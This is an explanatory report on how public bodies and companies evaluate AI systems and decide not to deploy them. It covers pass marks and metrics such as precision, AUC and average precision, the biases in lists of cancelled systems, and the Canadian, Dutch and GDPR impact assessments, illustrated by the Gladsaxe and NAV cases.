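# When organisations evaluate an AI system and decide not to deploy it

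## What it means to evaluate an AI system and not deploy it

Nebraska Medicine, an American hospital system, piloted an AI tool for its cancer registry, the file of standard details it keeps on cancer patients. Bruce (2026) reports in *The pilot we killed* that the tool's accuracy levelled off near 80% and the hospital system ended the pilot.

Non-deployment is a decision not to put an AI system into regular use after someone has assessed, tested or piloted it. The evidence gathered may be thin, but a project that ran out of money before anyone evaluated the system does not count. The organisation is usually a public body, such as a welfare office, a police force or a child protection agency, though hospitals and companies also make these decisions. The system may be a statistical model that gives each family a risk score, a face-matching product from a vendor, or a language model that drafts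 text.

Researchers mostly use wider terms. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson and colleagues, 2024) defines "abandonment" as a decision from above to stop developing, deploying or using "a harmful algorithmic system", usually after "calls from below". Non-deployment requires neither harm nor protest. Nebraska Medicine's problem, for example, was accuracy. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) drops the condition of harm. It uses "non-development" for a decision not to build a proposed system, and "abandonment" for a decision to stop building or using one, at any time. "Abandonment" therefore covers both a system stopped the week before launch and one withdrawn after ten years of use, which are very different events for someone running a review. Before launch, the evidence comes mainly from the organisation's own tests, and few people outside it have been affected. After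 launch, the evidence can include complaints, press reports and court cases.

### Five outcomes

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues sorted 61 cancelled or paused government systems by the stage at which they stopped. Their categories are a good start, but they group testing with piloting. A pilot can change what happens to a real applicant and a test on closed files cannot, so it is better to separate them, which gives five outcomes.

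An organisation can decide against deploying a system before building it. One respondent to a survey by Chappidi and Singh described a project to identify fishing vessels with high-risk labour practices. The team abandoned the project while still defining the problem, because it could not easily get a complete and reliable record of which vessels had offended. This counts as non-deployment because the team examined the data and found it inadequate, whereas a proposal dropped because a manager changed jobs would not count.

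Other systems stop in testing. Japan's Children and Families Agency postponed the release of a child protection tool after a test on 100 past cases, as Kishimoto and Kudo (2025) recount in *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment*. Others, like the Nebraska registry tool, stop after a pilot. Both are clear cases of evaluation without deployment, except when a pilot runs so long, and covers so many people, that it amounts to regular use. A planned end date and a decision due on that date are reasonable signs that a system is still in a pilot.

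Banning a technology in advance differs from evaluating a system and deciding not to deploy it. Several governments have prohibited or suspended facial recognition, and their lawmakers judged a whole class of technology without necessarily evaluating any one product. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. Redden and colleagues classified many of these bans as pre-emptive, but warn that police in some of the places may already have tried the technology through outside suppliers such as Clearview AI, which sells face searches.

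The last outcome is decommissioning, which means withdrawing a system that was already in regular use. Michigan's unemployment agency did this in 2015, when it stopped using MiDAS for automated fraud assessments after about two years. Decommissioning gets most of the public attention and makes up about half of the list that Redden and colleagues compiled. It is not a refusal to deploy, though it can show what an earlier review missed.

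None of the five has to be final. Revival is the return of a stopped system in another form, place or contract, and Chappidi and Singh found it often enough to call it a likely outcome. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its algorithm and kept the rest. Any statement that an organisation "did not deploy" a system therefore needs to include the date and the version it rejected.

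### From proposal to rollout

A project usually begins with a proposal from a sponsor, the unit or official that wants the system and answers for the project. The organisation then carries out an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of the system's likely effects on people before it is used. Next, staff test the system on closed cases and compare its output with what caseworkers decided or with what happened later. If the results are good enough, the organisation runs a pilot, a limited trial in real work, where the output can affect real people. The last step is purchase or rollout. Some projects skip steps or take them in a different order, but most review procedures are based on this sequence.

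At any of these points, an organisation can plan a gate, where someone must approve the project before it continues. What a gate can accomplish depends on how much people know by then.

At the proposal stage, reviewers have to decide whether to use AI for the task at all. Many organisations have no set process for this decision. In *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Ozer and Hirsch complain that too many American state leaders jump to the "how" of AI before deciding whether a system is appropriate. Their policy memo does not measure how common this is, but most of the 28 practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey also reported no set process for deciding whether to build. The sample is small, and the respondents were volunteers from professional networks, but the individual cases show how the lack of a process wastes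 work. Two teams that had struggled to obtain ground truth, meaning reliable answers against which to check a model, trained one anyway and stopped only afterwards. The fishing vessel team had the same problem and stopped before building anything.

At the impact assessment stage, reviewers have a design but often no output to examine. They can work out who could be harmed, what the law allows the organisation to do with the data, and how a person could contest a result. They may approve, refuse, or approve with conditions. Conditional approval is the hardest decision to judge from outside, because a condition has force only if somebody later checks that the sponsor met it.

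After testing a system on past cases, an organisation can decide from the score alone whether to go ahead, provided it set a pass mark before the test. Without one, a sponsor can call any result promising. Kishimoto and Kudo argue for fixing the criteria for continuing or stopping in advance, because government offices find it very hard to halt a programme once it has begun. Even a clear pass leaves doubt about what the test measured. If the test compares the system's output with caseworkers' decisions, a high score shows agreement with the caseworkers, including in the cases they got wrong.

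A pilot can show things that tests on closed files cannot, such as whether staff open the tool at all and whether it fits the software they already use. Chappidi and Singh list low adoption in a pilot among the reasons for abandoning a system. A pilot is also the first step at which an error can hurt someone, so deciding whether to continue is as justified before the pilot as after it.

At purchase or rollout, the remaining questions are mostly about price, upkeep, contract terms and legal liability. Refusing is most awkward at this stage because the organisation has already spent money and the sponsor has probably made promises.

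### Reading the error figures

Much of the evidence considered at these gates consists of error figures, which are easy to misread when a system is meant to detect something rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are at risk, and a system flags 25 cases, 10 of them correctly.

| | Truly at risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 935 | 975 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

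Precision is the share of flagged cases that the system was right to flag, here 10 of 25, or 40%. Recall is the share of cases needing a flag that the system flags, here 10 of 50, or 20%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system sorts correctly, here 10 rightly flagged plus 935 rightly left unflagged out of 1,000, or 94.5%. The high accuracy is misleading, because a system that flagged nobody would get all 950 safe cases right and score 95%.

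So accuracy is close to useless for rare outcomes, and a review that reports only accuracy has not shown that the system works. Chappidi and Singh consider F1, which combines precision and recall, a better measure for imbalanced data. In this example, F1 is about 0.27 for the first system and zero for the one that flags nobody.

Whether 40% precision is good enough depends on what happens after a case is flagged. Twenty-five cases picked at random would include only one or two children truly at risk, a precision of 5%, so the system does eight times better than chance. Making 15 needless phone calls may be acceptable if it means finding 10 children in danger, but removing 15 children from their homes needlessly is not. The low recall is also harmful, because 40 children at risk get no flag and a busy caseworker may take the missing flag as reassurance.

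The false positive share is the percentage of a group that is wrongly flagged. With 15 wrong flags among all 1,000 people, it is 1.5%. (The more familiar false positive rate divides by the 950 who are not at risk.) The share is useful for comparing groups. If 400 of the people are immigrants and 9 of the 15 wrong flags fall on them, their false positive share is 2.25%, against 1% for everyone else. Other measures of fairness may rank the groups differently.

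All these figures are calculated from a fixed set of flags. Many systems instead give each case a score, and the agency flags cases that score above a cutoff it chooses. Lowering the cutoff catches more of the cases at risk but usually adds false alarms, so recall rises and precision tends to fall. To judge the scores before anyone has chosen a cutoff, evaluators use measures of the whole ranking, two of which are very common.

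Average precision is calculated from a list of cases sorted from the highest score to the lowest. It is the average of the precision values at each case that is truly at risk, where each value covers the list down to that case. If a list has three such cases, in 1st, 3rd and 10th place, the values are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/10, which average about 0.66. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of cases at risk, which is 0.05 in the example of 1,000.

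AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen case at risk has a higher score than a randomly chosen case not at risk. It too runs from 0 to 1, but random scoring gives 0.5 however rare the outcome is. A large number of obviously safe cases pushes AUC up. Suppose the 95 highest scores among the 1,000 cases all belong to people who are not at risk, and the 50 people at risk come next. Each of the 50 still outranks 855 of the 950 safe cases, so the AUC is 0.90, which most people would call strong. But the average precision is about 0.20, because a caseworker starting from the top of the list would open 95 files before reaching a child at risk.

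What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research centre, used real records to test whether machine learning could predict outcomes such as a child's case escalating to a child protection plan. These outcomes were rare, occurring in between 2% and 17% of cases. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* reports that, before the analysis, the researchers set a pass mark of 0.65 in average precision, lower than they would recommend for a model in actual use. None of the 24 models reached it. Ten would have passed if the measure had been AUC, but the researchers dismissed this as an "easy win" because those scores came mostly from recognising children who were not at risk.

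Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reported that the models missed four in five children at risk and that about six in ten of their flags were wrong. These figures match the 20% recall and 40% precision in the table above. The article also gave the pass mark as "65% precision", which a reader could easily mistake for precision at one cutoff. A result can be compared with a pass mark only if both use the same measure.

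### Altering a decision or recording it

When a panel advises against deployment after a thorough evaluation, its report may have stopped a system that the sponsor was about to launch. Or the sponsor may have lost interest or the budget months earlier, and the panel supplied the reasons afterwards. The report could read almost the same in either case. Approvals raise the same doubt, since even a thorough panel can have no influence on a project that its superiors have already promised to deliver.

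The survey by Chappidi and Singh includes five projects that continued although the respondent thought the organisation should have stopped. One was a system for extracting lease details from documents. The respondent had assessed it and warned that the model might make things up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first", and the assessment had no effect.

For each case of non-deployment, and each procedure that is supposed to produce one, it matters whether the review changed the decision or only recorded it. Telling which requires working out what the organisation would have done without a review.

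## What the lists of cancelled systems show and miss

Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, compiled the best-known list of cancelled AI systems, which covers 61 government systems. They did the research between February and September 2020, before language models had spread through government offices.

They found the systems by asking researchers and civil society groups in several countries for examples, and by running keyword searches of news reports, government documents and organisations' websites. They accept that the list may be incomplete. Part of their aim was to see how much an outsider could easily find in public sources.

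### When and why the 61 systems stopped

| Stage | Systems |
|---|---|
| In development or investigation | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After implementation or use | 31 |
| Banned or suspended in advance | 18 |

Only 12 of the 61 systems stopped during development or after a pilot or test, the stages where non-deployment would appear. Excluding bans leaves 43 systems, 72% of which had already gone into use. The classification by stage is approximate. Redden and colleagues list the German state of Baden-Württemberg among the places that "stopped using" PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, but elsewhere in the same study they say the state trialled it and decided, after an outside review, not to implement it.

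Most systems had more than one reason for stopping. The study records 147 reasons for the 61 systems, or about 2.4 each. The most common was the government's own doubt about whether the system worked, which played a part in 31 cases. Criticism or protest from civil society played a part in 26, critical media investigations in 24, legal action in 19, and problems with procurement or ownership in 6. (The 31 systems with doubts about effectiveness are not the same group as the 31 that stopped after use.)

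These counts do not show which reason was decisive. If a newspaper investigation led to an official review that found the system did not work, that one cancellation would count under three headings. Critical reviews by government bodies almost always came with critical press coverage. Of the 19 cases listed under "legal action", 9 were city councils banning facial recognition or predictive policing, so treating all 19 as lawsuits would greatly overstate the role of the courts.

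Of the 31 systems stopped after they had been in use, 17 had attracted investigative or critical media coverage and 18 had faced a government review or legal challenge. These figures could give the impression that organisations mostly stop AI systems late and under outside pressure.

### Ninety-one incidents and twelve projects

A newer and larger count seems to support that conclusion. In October 2025, Chappidi and Singh searched the 2,109 entries in the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. They found 143 entries with words such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal" in the field that records how the organisation responded. After reading each one, they removed 52 because no AI system was involved or because the organisation had only altered the system or had brought it back. Of the remaining 91 abandonments, 77 (85%)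 came after deployment, about 5% at the proposal stage and about 5% during a pilot.

This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both collections depend heavily on news coverage. If journalists rarely hear about systems cancelled before launch, both collections will underrepresent them, and a larger database will not fix that. The 40 cases that Johnson and colleagues used to describe campaigns against algorithms have a similar slant.

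Chappidi and Singh added their survey of practitioners because they knew that the database over-represented deployed systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects, 23 projects that the respondents considered justified, and 5 that went ahead against their judgement. Only one of the 12 abandoned projects had reached deployment. The others stopped while the team was defining the problem, collecting data, or evaluating or retraining a model.

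The reasons were different too. The table below gives the number of cases in which each kind of reason played a part.

| Reason | Database (91 abandoned) | Survey (12 abandoned) | Survey, with the 5 that continued (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 (89%) | 3 (25%) | 3 |
| Feedback from stakeholders | 45 (49%) | 6 (50%) | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 (41%) | 1 (8%) | 1 |
| Development problems | 23 (25%) | 11 (92%) | 14 |
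| Organisational dynamics | 10 (11%) | 8 (67%) | 9 |
| Lack of resources | 4 (4%) | 6 (50%) | 9 |

The first and last columns come from the paper's summary table. The paper's text gives different totals for the database, such as 3 cases with organisational reasons instead of 10, and 48 with stakeholder feedback instead of 45. The middle column is a count from the paper's case-by-case listing, because the summary table combines the abandoned projects with those that continued. An appendix classifies one of the 12 projects differently, which would change several of these counts by one.

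Ethical concerns such as discrimination and privacy dominate the database, whereas nearly every abandoned project in the survey had trouble with development. Four of the 12 teams lacked ground truth, four had not properly defined success, and five reported too little support from leaders. Three found it easier to buy a tool or have someone else build it, so those organisations may well have ended up using AI for the same task.

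Stakeholder feedback appears in about half of the cases in both sources, but the label covers different things. In the database it often means anger on social media, criticism from advocacy groups or press investigations. In the survey it was mostly advice against building the system from people the team had consulted. A reviewer who wants to know whether consultation can stop a project will learn more from the six survey cases than from the 45 in the database.

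It may be partly true that ethical concerns lead organisations to stop systems after launch and practical trouble leads them to stop earlier, since a system that nobody has used has not yet hurt anyone. But the two sources also differ in who describes the decision. Outsiders can see a protest but usually not a budget meeting, and insiders may find it more comfortable to report a shortage of data than a worry about discrimination. When Stanford took down Alpaca, a language model that critics had accused of spreading misinformation, its spokesperson's public statement mentioned only the cost of keeping it running. Someone working from press reports could give a different reason for that decision than someone working from the statement.

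The organisations also differ, since more of the survey respondents worked in technology companies than in government. The survey covers only 12 abandoned projects, so a single case changes a percentage by about eight points. It is good evidence that projects stop for reasons the database seldom records, but it cannot show how common each reason is in public bodies.

### Why quiet refusals go missing

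In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions dropped six AI prototypes for the welfare system. According to Tech Monitor, this became known through freedom of information requests by the *Guardian*. The prototypes had run into problems with scalability, reliability and testing. The department's annual report had presented two of them, A-cubed and Aigent, as successful proofs of concept. A-cubed was meant to help job centre staff guide people into work, and Aigent was meant to speed up disability benefit claims. Without the requests, people relying on public documents would still have thought these two were successes.

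This is typical of systems stopped before launch. No claimant has received a wrong decision, so nobody has grounds to complain or sue, and the sponsor has little reason to announce that it abandoned a project after months of work. A system that wrongly accuses thousands of people of fraud leads to court cases and news coverage. Any list that relies on public evidence will therefore include most of the scandals but few of the systems rejected before launch.

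The Dutch national auditor, the Algemene Rekenkamer, avoided this problem in *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) by asking 70 central government organisations to list every AI system they were using or had experimented with in the previous five years. All 70 replied, listing 433 systems. Of these, 120 were in use, 167 were continuing experiments, 141 had ended and 5 had an unknown status. Of the 141 that had ended, 121 were experiments and 20 had been in use.

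Of the ended Dutch systems, 86% stopped before regular use, whereas 85% of the abandoned systems in the incident database stopped after it. Differences in visibility alone could produce this reversal. Suppose the public had heard about nine in ten of the 20 Dutch systems withdrawn from use, but only one in forty of the 121 ended experiments. A researcher working from public sources would find 18 withdrawn systems and 3 ended experiments, and would report that 86% of stopped systems had stopped after deployment. These rates are invented, but they do not seem far-fetched.

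The conclusion that organisations mostly stop AI systems late is therefore wrong for Dutch central government, judging by the organisations' own answers, which the Netherlands Court of Audit did not check. But many of these systems probably ended for reasons that had little to do with how well they worked, so the endings do not show that reviews were stopping bad systems. The organisations judged that 82 of the 141 ended systems had performed as expected or better, according to the auditor's English summary, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). Some organisations mentioned weak predictive power or negative advice from the legal department, which sound like the results of a review. Others had no capacity to develop the experiment further.

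### What a denominator adds

A list of stopped systems also lacks a denominator, the total number of systems that could have been stopped. Of the 61 systems in the Data Justice Lab study, 33 were in North America and 32 were in policing and law. North American agencies might be worse at choosing systems, they might try more of them, or journalists there might find it easier to get documents. The list does not show which of these explanations are correct.

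The same gap can make a careful organisation look better or worse than a careless one. Suppose two agencies each consider 20 systems, five of them harmful. The first finds all five in testing and drops them without an announcement, so it never appears on any list. The second launches all 20 and withdraws two after a scandal. One reader might take the second agency's two entries on a list of cancelled systems as a sign of incompetence, and another might see an admirable willingness to stop.

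In the Dutch figures, 140 systems had at some point reached regular use (120 still in use and 20 withdrawn), while 121 experiments ended without doing so. Roughly 46% of the systems with a known outcome therefore never reached regular use. The true share could be higher, because staff forget old experiments, or lower, because some experiments were only ever meant for learning. The figure includes projects that ended for any reason, so it can't show how many a formal review would refuse.

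Many inventories are less useful because they begin with systems that somebody has already publicised. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre collected AI cases from national repositories, research studies, news articles and a survey. Only 4% of these cases were no longer in use (JRC, 2023), compared with a third of the Dutch systems. A later Commission database is skewed in the same way. *Adoption of AI, Blockchain and other emerging technologies* (Brizuela, Montino and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,295 AI cases from a collection of "piloted and implemented" solutions. It recommends assessing early whether a project can be implemented, so that a pilot is less likely to be discontinued. This is sensible advice for avoiding wasted effort, but it treats a discontinued pilot as a failure, when the pilot may have succeeded in showing that the system should not be deployed.

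The newest large count comes from the United States, where federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports about 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventory, roughly 9% of them retired. Under the *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) from the White House budget office (OMB), an agency marks a use as retired only if it was in the previous year's inventory and the agency has since stopped developing or using it, so a project that begins and ends between two inventories never appears in either.

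The rule also makes 9% too low as a retirement rate, because the total includes many new entries that could not have been retired. Dividing the retired uses by the previous year's inventory gives a better rate. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth since 2024 at 69%, which implies a little over 2,100 entries in 2024 and a retirement rate of about 15%. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives a 2024 total of 1,757, which would make the rate about 18%. Both rates include abandoned pilots as well as old systems that agencies switched off after years of service.

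The inventory form has no question about why a use ended. Its questions about testing and impact assessment apply only to fully deployed systems that the agency considers high-impact, so a pilot that failed its test can appear as retired with no mention of the test. Systems are also difficult to follow from one year to the next because, as Brookings points out, some agencies do not give their uses a permanent identifier. Changes in reporting can also look like changes in practice. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects.

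### Where to look for cases

Algorithm registers, the public lists in which governments describe their systems, are the obvious starting point, and are most useful when they include projects still in development. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) describes a register of over 400 systems, from early exploration to full deployment. But coverage varies widely. Only 22 of the 433 systems that Dutch organisations reported to the auditor were in the national register.

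Registers also record current systems better than discontinued ones. American agencies can drop a retired use from the inventory after listing it as retired once. Researchers can find dropped entries by saving a copy of a register each year and comparing it with the next year's. A missing entry may only have been renamed, but it gives them a specific project to ask about.

Audit reports are rarer and usually better, because an auditor can question organisations that would not answer a journalist. Parliamentary papers sometimes include decisions that no department has announced. For example, Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that a British minister wrote to a parliamentary committee in 2026 that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had closed some internal AI pilots. The stated reason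 was to speed up the replacement of outdated systems, so these closures should not count as refusals unless someone finds that an evaluation led to them. Local council minutes can contain votes on contracts, budgets and bans, and agenda papers may include the evaluation itself.

Official accounts of AI programmes are less helpful. *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026), by Britain's Government Digital Service, acknowledges that projects were slow to expand beyond the pilot stage and that teams struggled to show value early. It gives figures for successful projects but names none that stopped.

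Information requests can fill some of these gaps, though the person asking has to know roughly what to ask for. Joanna Redden, who led the Data Justice Lab study, combined them with news reports and parliamentary documents to build a separate Canadian register of 303 automated tools, described in CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. A practical method is to ask what happened to each pilot that a department praised in last year's annual report. The request should name the project and ask for the evaluation report, any pass mark, the record of the decision and the dates. The dates matter most for judging a review because they show whether the evaluation came before the decision.

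## Assessing a proposal before anything is built

A public body can refuse an AI system on the basis of a written proposal, before there is any output to test. Canada requires federal departments to score such proposals, Dutch public bodies have a questionnaire about fundamental rights, and EU data protection law requires an assessment for much of the same work. All three produce a document, but they differ in whether anyone has to act on a bad result.

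### How Canada scores a proposal

Canadian departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as who receives a benefit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about the measures a department takes to manage it.

Answers to the risk questions can add points to a raw impact score, which has a maximum of 169. These questions cover the reasons for automating, the legal authority for the project, the algorithm, the type of decision, the effects on people and the data. Effects and data account for 107 of the points. The mitigation questions have a separate score, with a maximum of 77. Their topics include consultation, data quality, privacy and how people can challenge a decision.

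If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, which in practice means 62 points, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. Below 62 it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, places the system in one of four impact levels. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets duties for each level in an appendix, and these are the ones that matter most for a refusal:

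| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision on a case | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert source | System may decide alone | No special approval |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert source | A person | Deputy head, the department's top official |
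| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two expert sources | A person | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Even a system with the highest possible score could go ahead if the Treasury Board approved it and the department met its other duties.

Suppose a department wants a system that selects disability claims for investigation. Its answers to the assessment give a raw score of 90 out of 169, or 53%, which puts the system in Level III. A mitigation score of 61 would leave it there, but with 62 the department deducts 15%, which lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, and moves the system to Level II. The system then no longer needs the deputy head's approval, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. Any system with a raw score from 87 to 99 can drop from Level III to Level II like this, so someone checking an assessment in that range should ask for evidence of every mitigation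 measure the department has claimed.

Small differences matter at the lower boundary too. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage a claims workload gives a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and Level I. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool had a maximum raw score of 126. If the department used that version, the system scored about 24%, and three more points would have put it in Level II. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, projects at Level II and above must undergo peer review.

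The scoring instructions are also a problem for early assessments. A team that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing the answer to a risk question makes the project look safer. At the start of design, a team may not know which data the system will use or how it will perform for different groups, and these questions are among those that carry the most points. The same rule lowers the mitigation score, but this doesn't correct the error, because a low mitigation score never raises the raw score.

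The Secretariat wants departments to complete the assessment when design begins and again before the system goes into production. The second assessment should correct guesses made in the first, but by then the department has paid for most of the work.

No score leads to automatic refusal, so a person has to decide to refuse a project. Departments must consult their lawyers at the concept stage, before they develop or buy anything, and the lawyers may find that the department has no authority for the project. Peer reviewers can advise against a design, and a deputy head or the Treasury Board can withhold approval.

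Officials may also have to approve the assessment itself. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed changing the duty from "completing and releasing" the results to "completing, approving and publishing" them. But approving an assessment can mean only agreeing that its answers are accurate. An official can agree that a system belongs in Level III without considering whether the department should have it.

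### The Dutch questions about rights

Utrecht University developed the Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) for the Interior Ministry in 2021. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) revised it. A group of four to seven people, including at least a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer, discusses a list of questions over several sessions and writes down the answers without giving a score.

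Part 1 is about why the organisation wants the system. The team describes the problem, the goal and the legal basis, and checks whether the EU's AI Act prohibits this kind of system. If it does, the organisation may not use it. This is the only answer in the questionnaire that rules a system out without being weighed against other considerations.

Part 2 covers the data and the algorithm. The team has to choose a measure of quality and state what result would be good enough. If they write down a number before testing, it becomes a pass mark. In Part 3, the team describes how staff will use the output, whether staff can depart from it, who could be harmed by its errors, and how the organisation will decide whether the system has succeeded.

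Part 4 deals with fundamental rights. The team lists the rights that the system would realistically affect and looks for legislation or case law that settles whether the effect is acceptable. If the law gives no full answer, they rate the infringement as serious, medium or light, depending on how important the right is and how far the system would restrict it. They then consider two things:

- **Effectiveness.** Is the system likely enough to achieve its goal to justify an infringement this serious?
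- **Necessity.** Is the system needed enough to justify the infringement, given the other ways of reaching the goal and any changes that would make the system less intrusive?

The more serious the infringement, the stronger the case for the system has to be. Suppose a town wants to predict which pupils will start missing school and send officials to their homes. If the team considers the visits a serious intrusion and expects the model to do little better than teachers' judgement, it should answer no to the question about effectiveness. A phone call from the school would be a lighter infringement, so a modest improvement might be enough. If the answer to either question is no, the team is instructed to stop Part 4 and go "back to the drawing board".

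In Part 5, the team weighs the interests the system would serve against those it would harm, considering how important each interest is and how likely it is to be affected. Gerards and colleagues accept that this can never be fully rational, because cost savings, privacy and environmental damage have no common unit. The team then writes advice for or against using the system, including any conditions. A responsible official or politician makes the decision and must explicitly accept or reject the remaining risks.

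So the IAMA can end in a refusal, and the advice has to address that possibility directly. The accompanying flowchart, however, doesn't include abandoning the project as an outcome. After the final weighing, a project either finishes or goes through mitigating measures and alternatives and starts the process again. The flowchart also defines a successful assessment as one in which the weighing of rights comes out positive. On that definition, a team that carefully assessed a system and advised against it would not have completed the assessment successfully.

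### What happened when Dutch organisations used it

*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 pilots of the assessment method, most of them in 2023. The participants included municipalities, provinces, the tax administration, the education inspectorate and the Marechaussee, a police force with military status. Staff from Utrecht University or the Rijks ICT Gilde, a government technology team, guided the sessions, which usually took about five hours in total.

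The study does not report that any of the 15 projects stopped. In some cases the system infringed no fundamental right, but the discussion exposed ethical problems serious enough that the participants had to review the case with the people responsible for it. The study does not identify these cases or describe what the organisations changed afterwards.

Almost all the participants brought an algorithm they had already developed or were already using, so most of the 15 pilots could not have stopped a project at the proposal stage. The results should therefore not be read as a refusal rate of zero. The organisations had volunteered, which Straatman and colleagues think made very risky or controversial algorithms less likely to appear. One of the 15 assessments was still unfinished when they wrote the report. Utrecht University did not, in principle, have access to the completed documents, and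 the Gilde gave no final advice on any algorithm. The pilots were meant to promote the method and collect feedback on it, and the results are much better evidence of whether people found it useful than of whether it affected decisions.

Participants found the assessment useful, including several who had been sceptical. But some organisations had not decided beforehand why they were doing it, who would receive it or whether it would feed into a go/no-go decision. Without a recipient, even a good discussion is unlikely to stop a proposal.

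In an interview published as the Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA in Action* (2024), Straatman said that Rotterdam first does a short scan of every algorithm to decide whether it needs a full assessment. Someone then has to sign off on the results and is accountable for them. In other organisations, Straatman said, the assessment often remains a one-off exercise.

A later study examined the documents themselves. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) evaluated ten completed assessments from five public organisations, all done with the 2021 version of the questionnaire. Four were of high quality. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. The gaps included some of the answers most likely to produce a refusal:

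- In three of the ten, it was unclear what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve.
- In four, the answer about the legal basis was incomplete.
- In the part on rights, the answers about necessity were the ones most often incomplete, mainly because the team had not examined alternatives or mitigating measures.

The sample is small and probably better than average, since the ministry had invited dozens of organisations and those that agreed to take part may have been more confident in their work. Blijden and colleagues also warn that a poor document can follow a good discussion. All five organisations said the assessment had started an ethical conversation that had previously been absent or much more limited. That is a benefit, but an official who was not in the room has only the document, and has little basis for rejecting the proposal if the document doesn't state the problem or the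 alternatives.

### Data protection law and the regulator

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has its own version, the data protection impact assessment. An organisation must do one before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Article 35 always requires one in some cases, such as systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and large-scale use of health data. Most systems that score families or benefit claimants will therefore need one.

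The organisation describes the processing and its purpose, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks to people, and sets out measures to reduce them. It must seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and the views of the people affected where appropriate. Blijden and colleagues received six privacy assessments along with the ten IAMAs. They found the privacy assessments more consistent than the IAMAs, with all six completed reasonably to excellently. One likely reason is that organisations were more familiar with privacy assessments. Organisations could turn to privacy regulators for guidance, but found few substantive guidelines for weighing other rights.

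If a GDPR assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the planned measures, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the data protection regulator before it starts the processing. The regulator has up to eight weeks to respond and can extend this by six. If it thinks the processing would break the law, it gives written advice, and it can also use its ordinary powers, including a ban on the processing. Neither the Canadian nor the Dutch assessment gives an independent body this kind of power.

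The weakness is that the organisation judges for itself how much risk remains. A sponsor who wants to avoid consulting the regulator can add a few safeguards on paper and conclude that the risk is no longer high. If an assessment starts with severe risks and ends with moderate ones, a reviewer should ask for evidence that each safeguard would work. A common safeguard is to have a caseworker check every flag, but this does little to reduce the risk if the caseworker has two minutes for each case.

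No safeguard can make up for a missing legal basis. A public body needs legal authority to use personal data for its tasks, and without it the body must stop, however accurate the system might be. The lack of a legal basis was central to two well-known Nordic cases.

### Gladsaxe and NAV

Gladsaxe, a municipality outside Copenhagen, wanted to find vulnerable children before anyone had reported a concern about them. Its model would combine information from different public services and give families points for risk factors, including divorce. Press reports in 2018 listed 3,000 points for mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dentist's appointment.

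Existing law did not let the municipality combine families' records for this purpose without their consent, so it sought an exemption. The Danish government planned legislation that would have allowed such profiling nationwide. The plans drew heavy criticism over surveillance of families, the government postponed the legislation, and Gladsaxe dropped the model.

The project could not proceed without new legislation, so opponents could stop it by blocking that legislation. But the legal problem alone did not settle the matter, because if parliament had passed the legislation, the same model could have gone ahead with the same points. The decision also left open whether the model would have found the right children. A refusal on legal grounds doesn't require evidence of the model's accuracy, but the project can be revived if the law changes.

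Norway's welfare agency, NAV, had a less intrusive purpose, which was to predict which people on sick leave would still need follow-up two months later. Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, reports in *NAV* that the welfare agency believed it was holding many unnecessary meetings, which took time from employers, doctors, people on sick leave and its own advisers.

NAV took the project to the authority's regulatory sandbox, where the regulator helps organisations work out how the law applies to new systems. According to NAV, the project ran from spring to autumn 2021 and aimed to clarify whether using AI would be lawful and how to profile people fairly and openly. NAV's final report (2022) covers legal basis, fairness and explainability.

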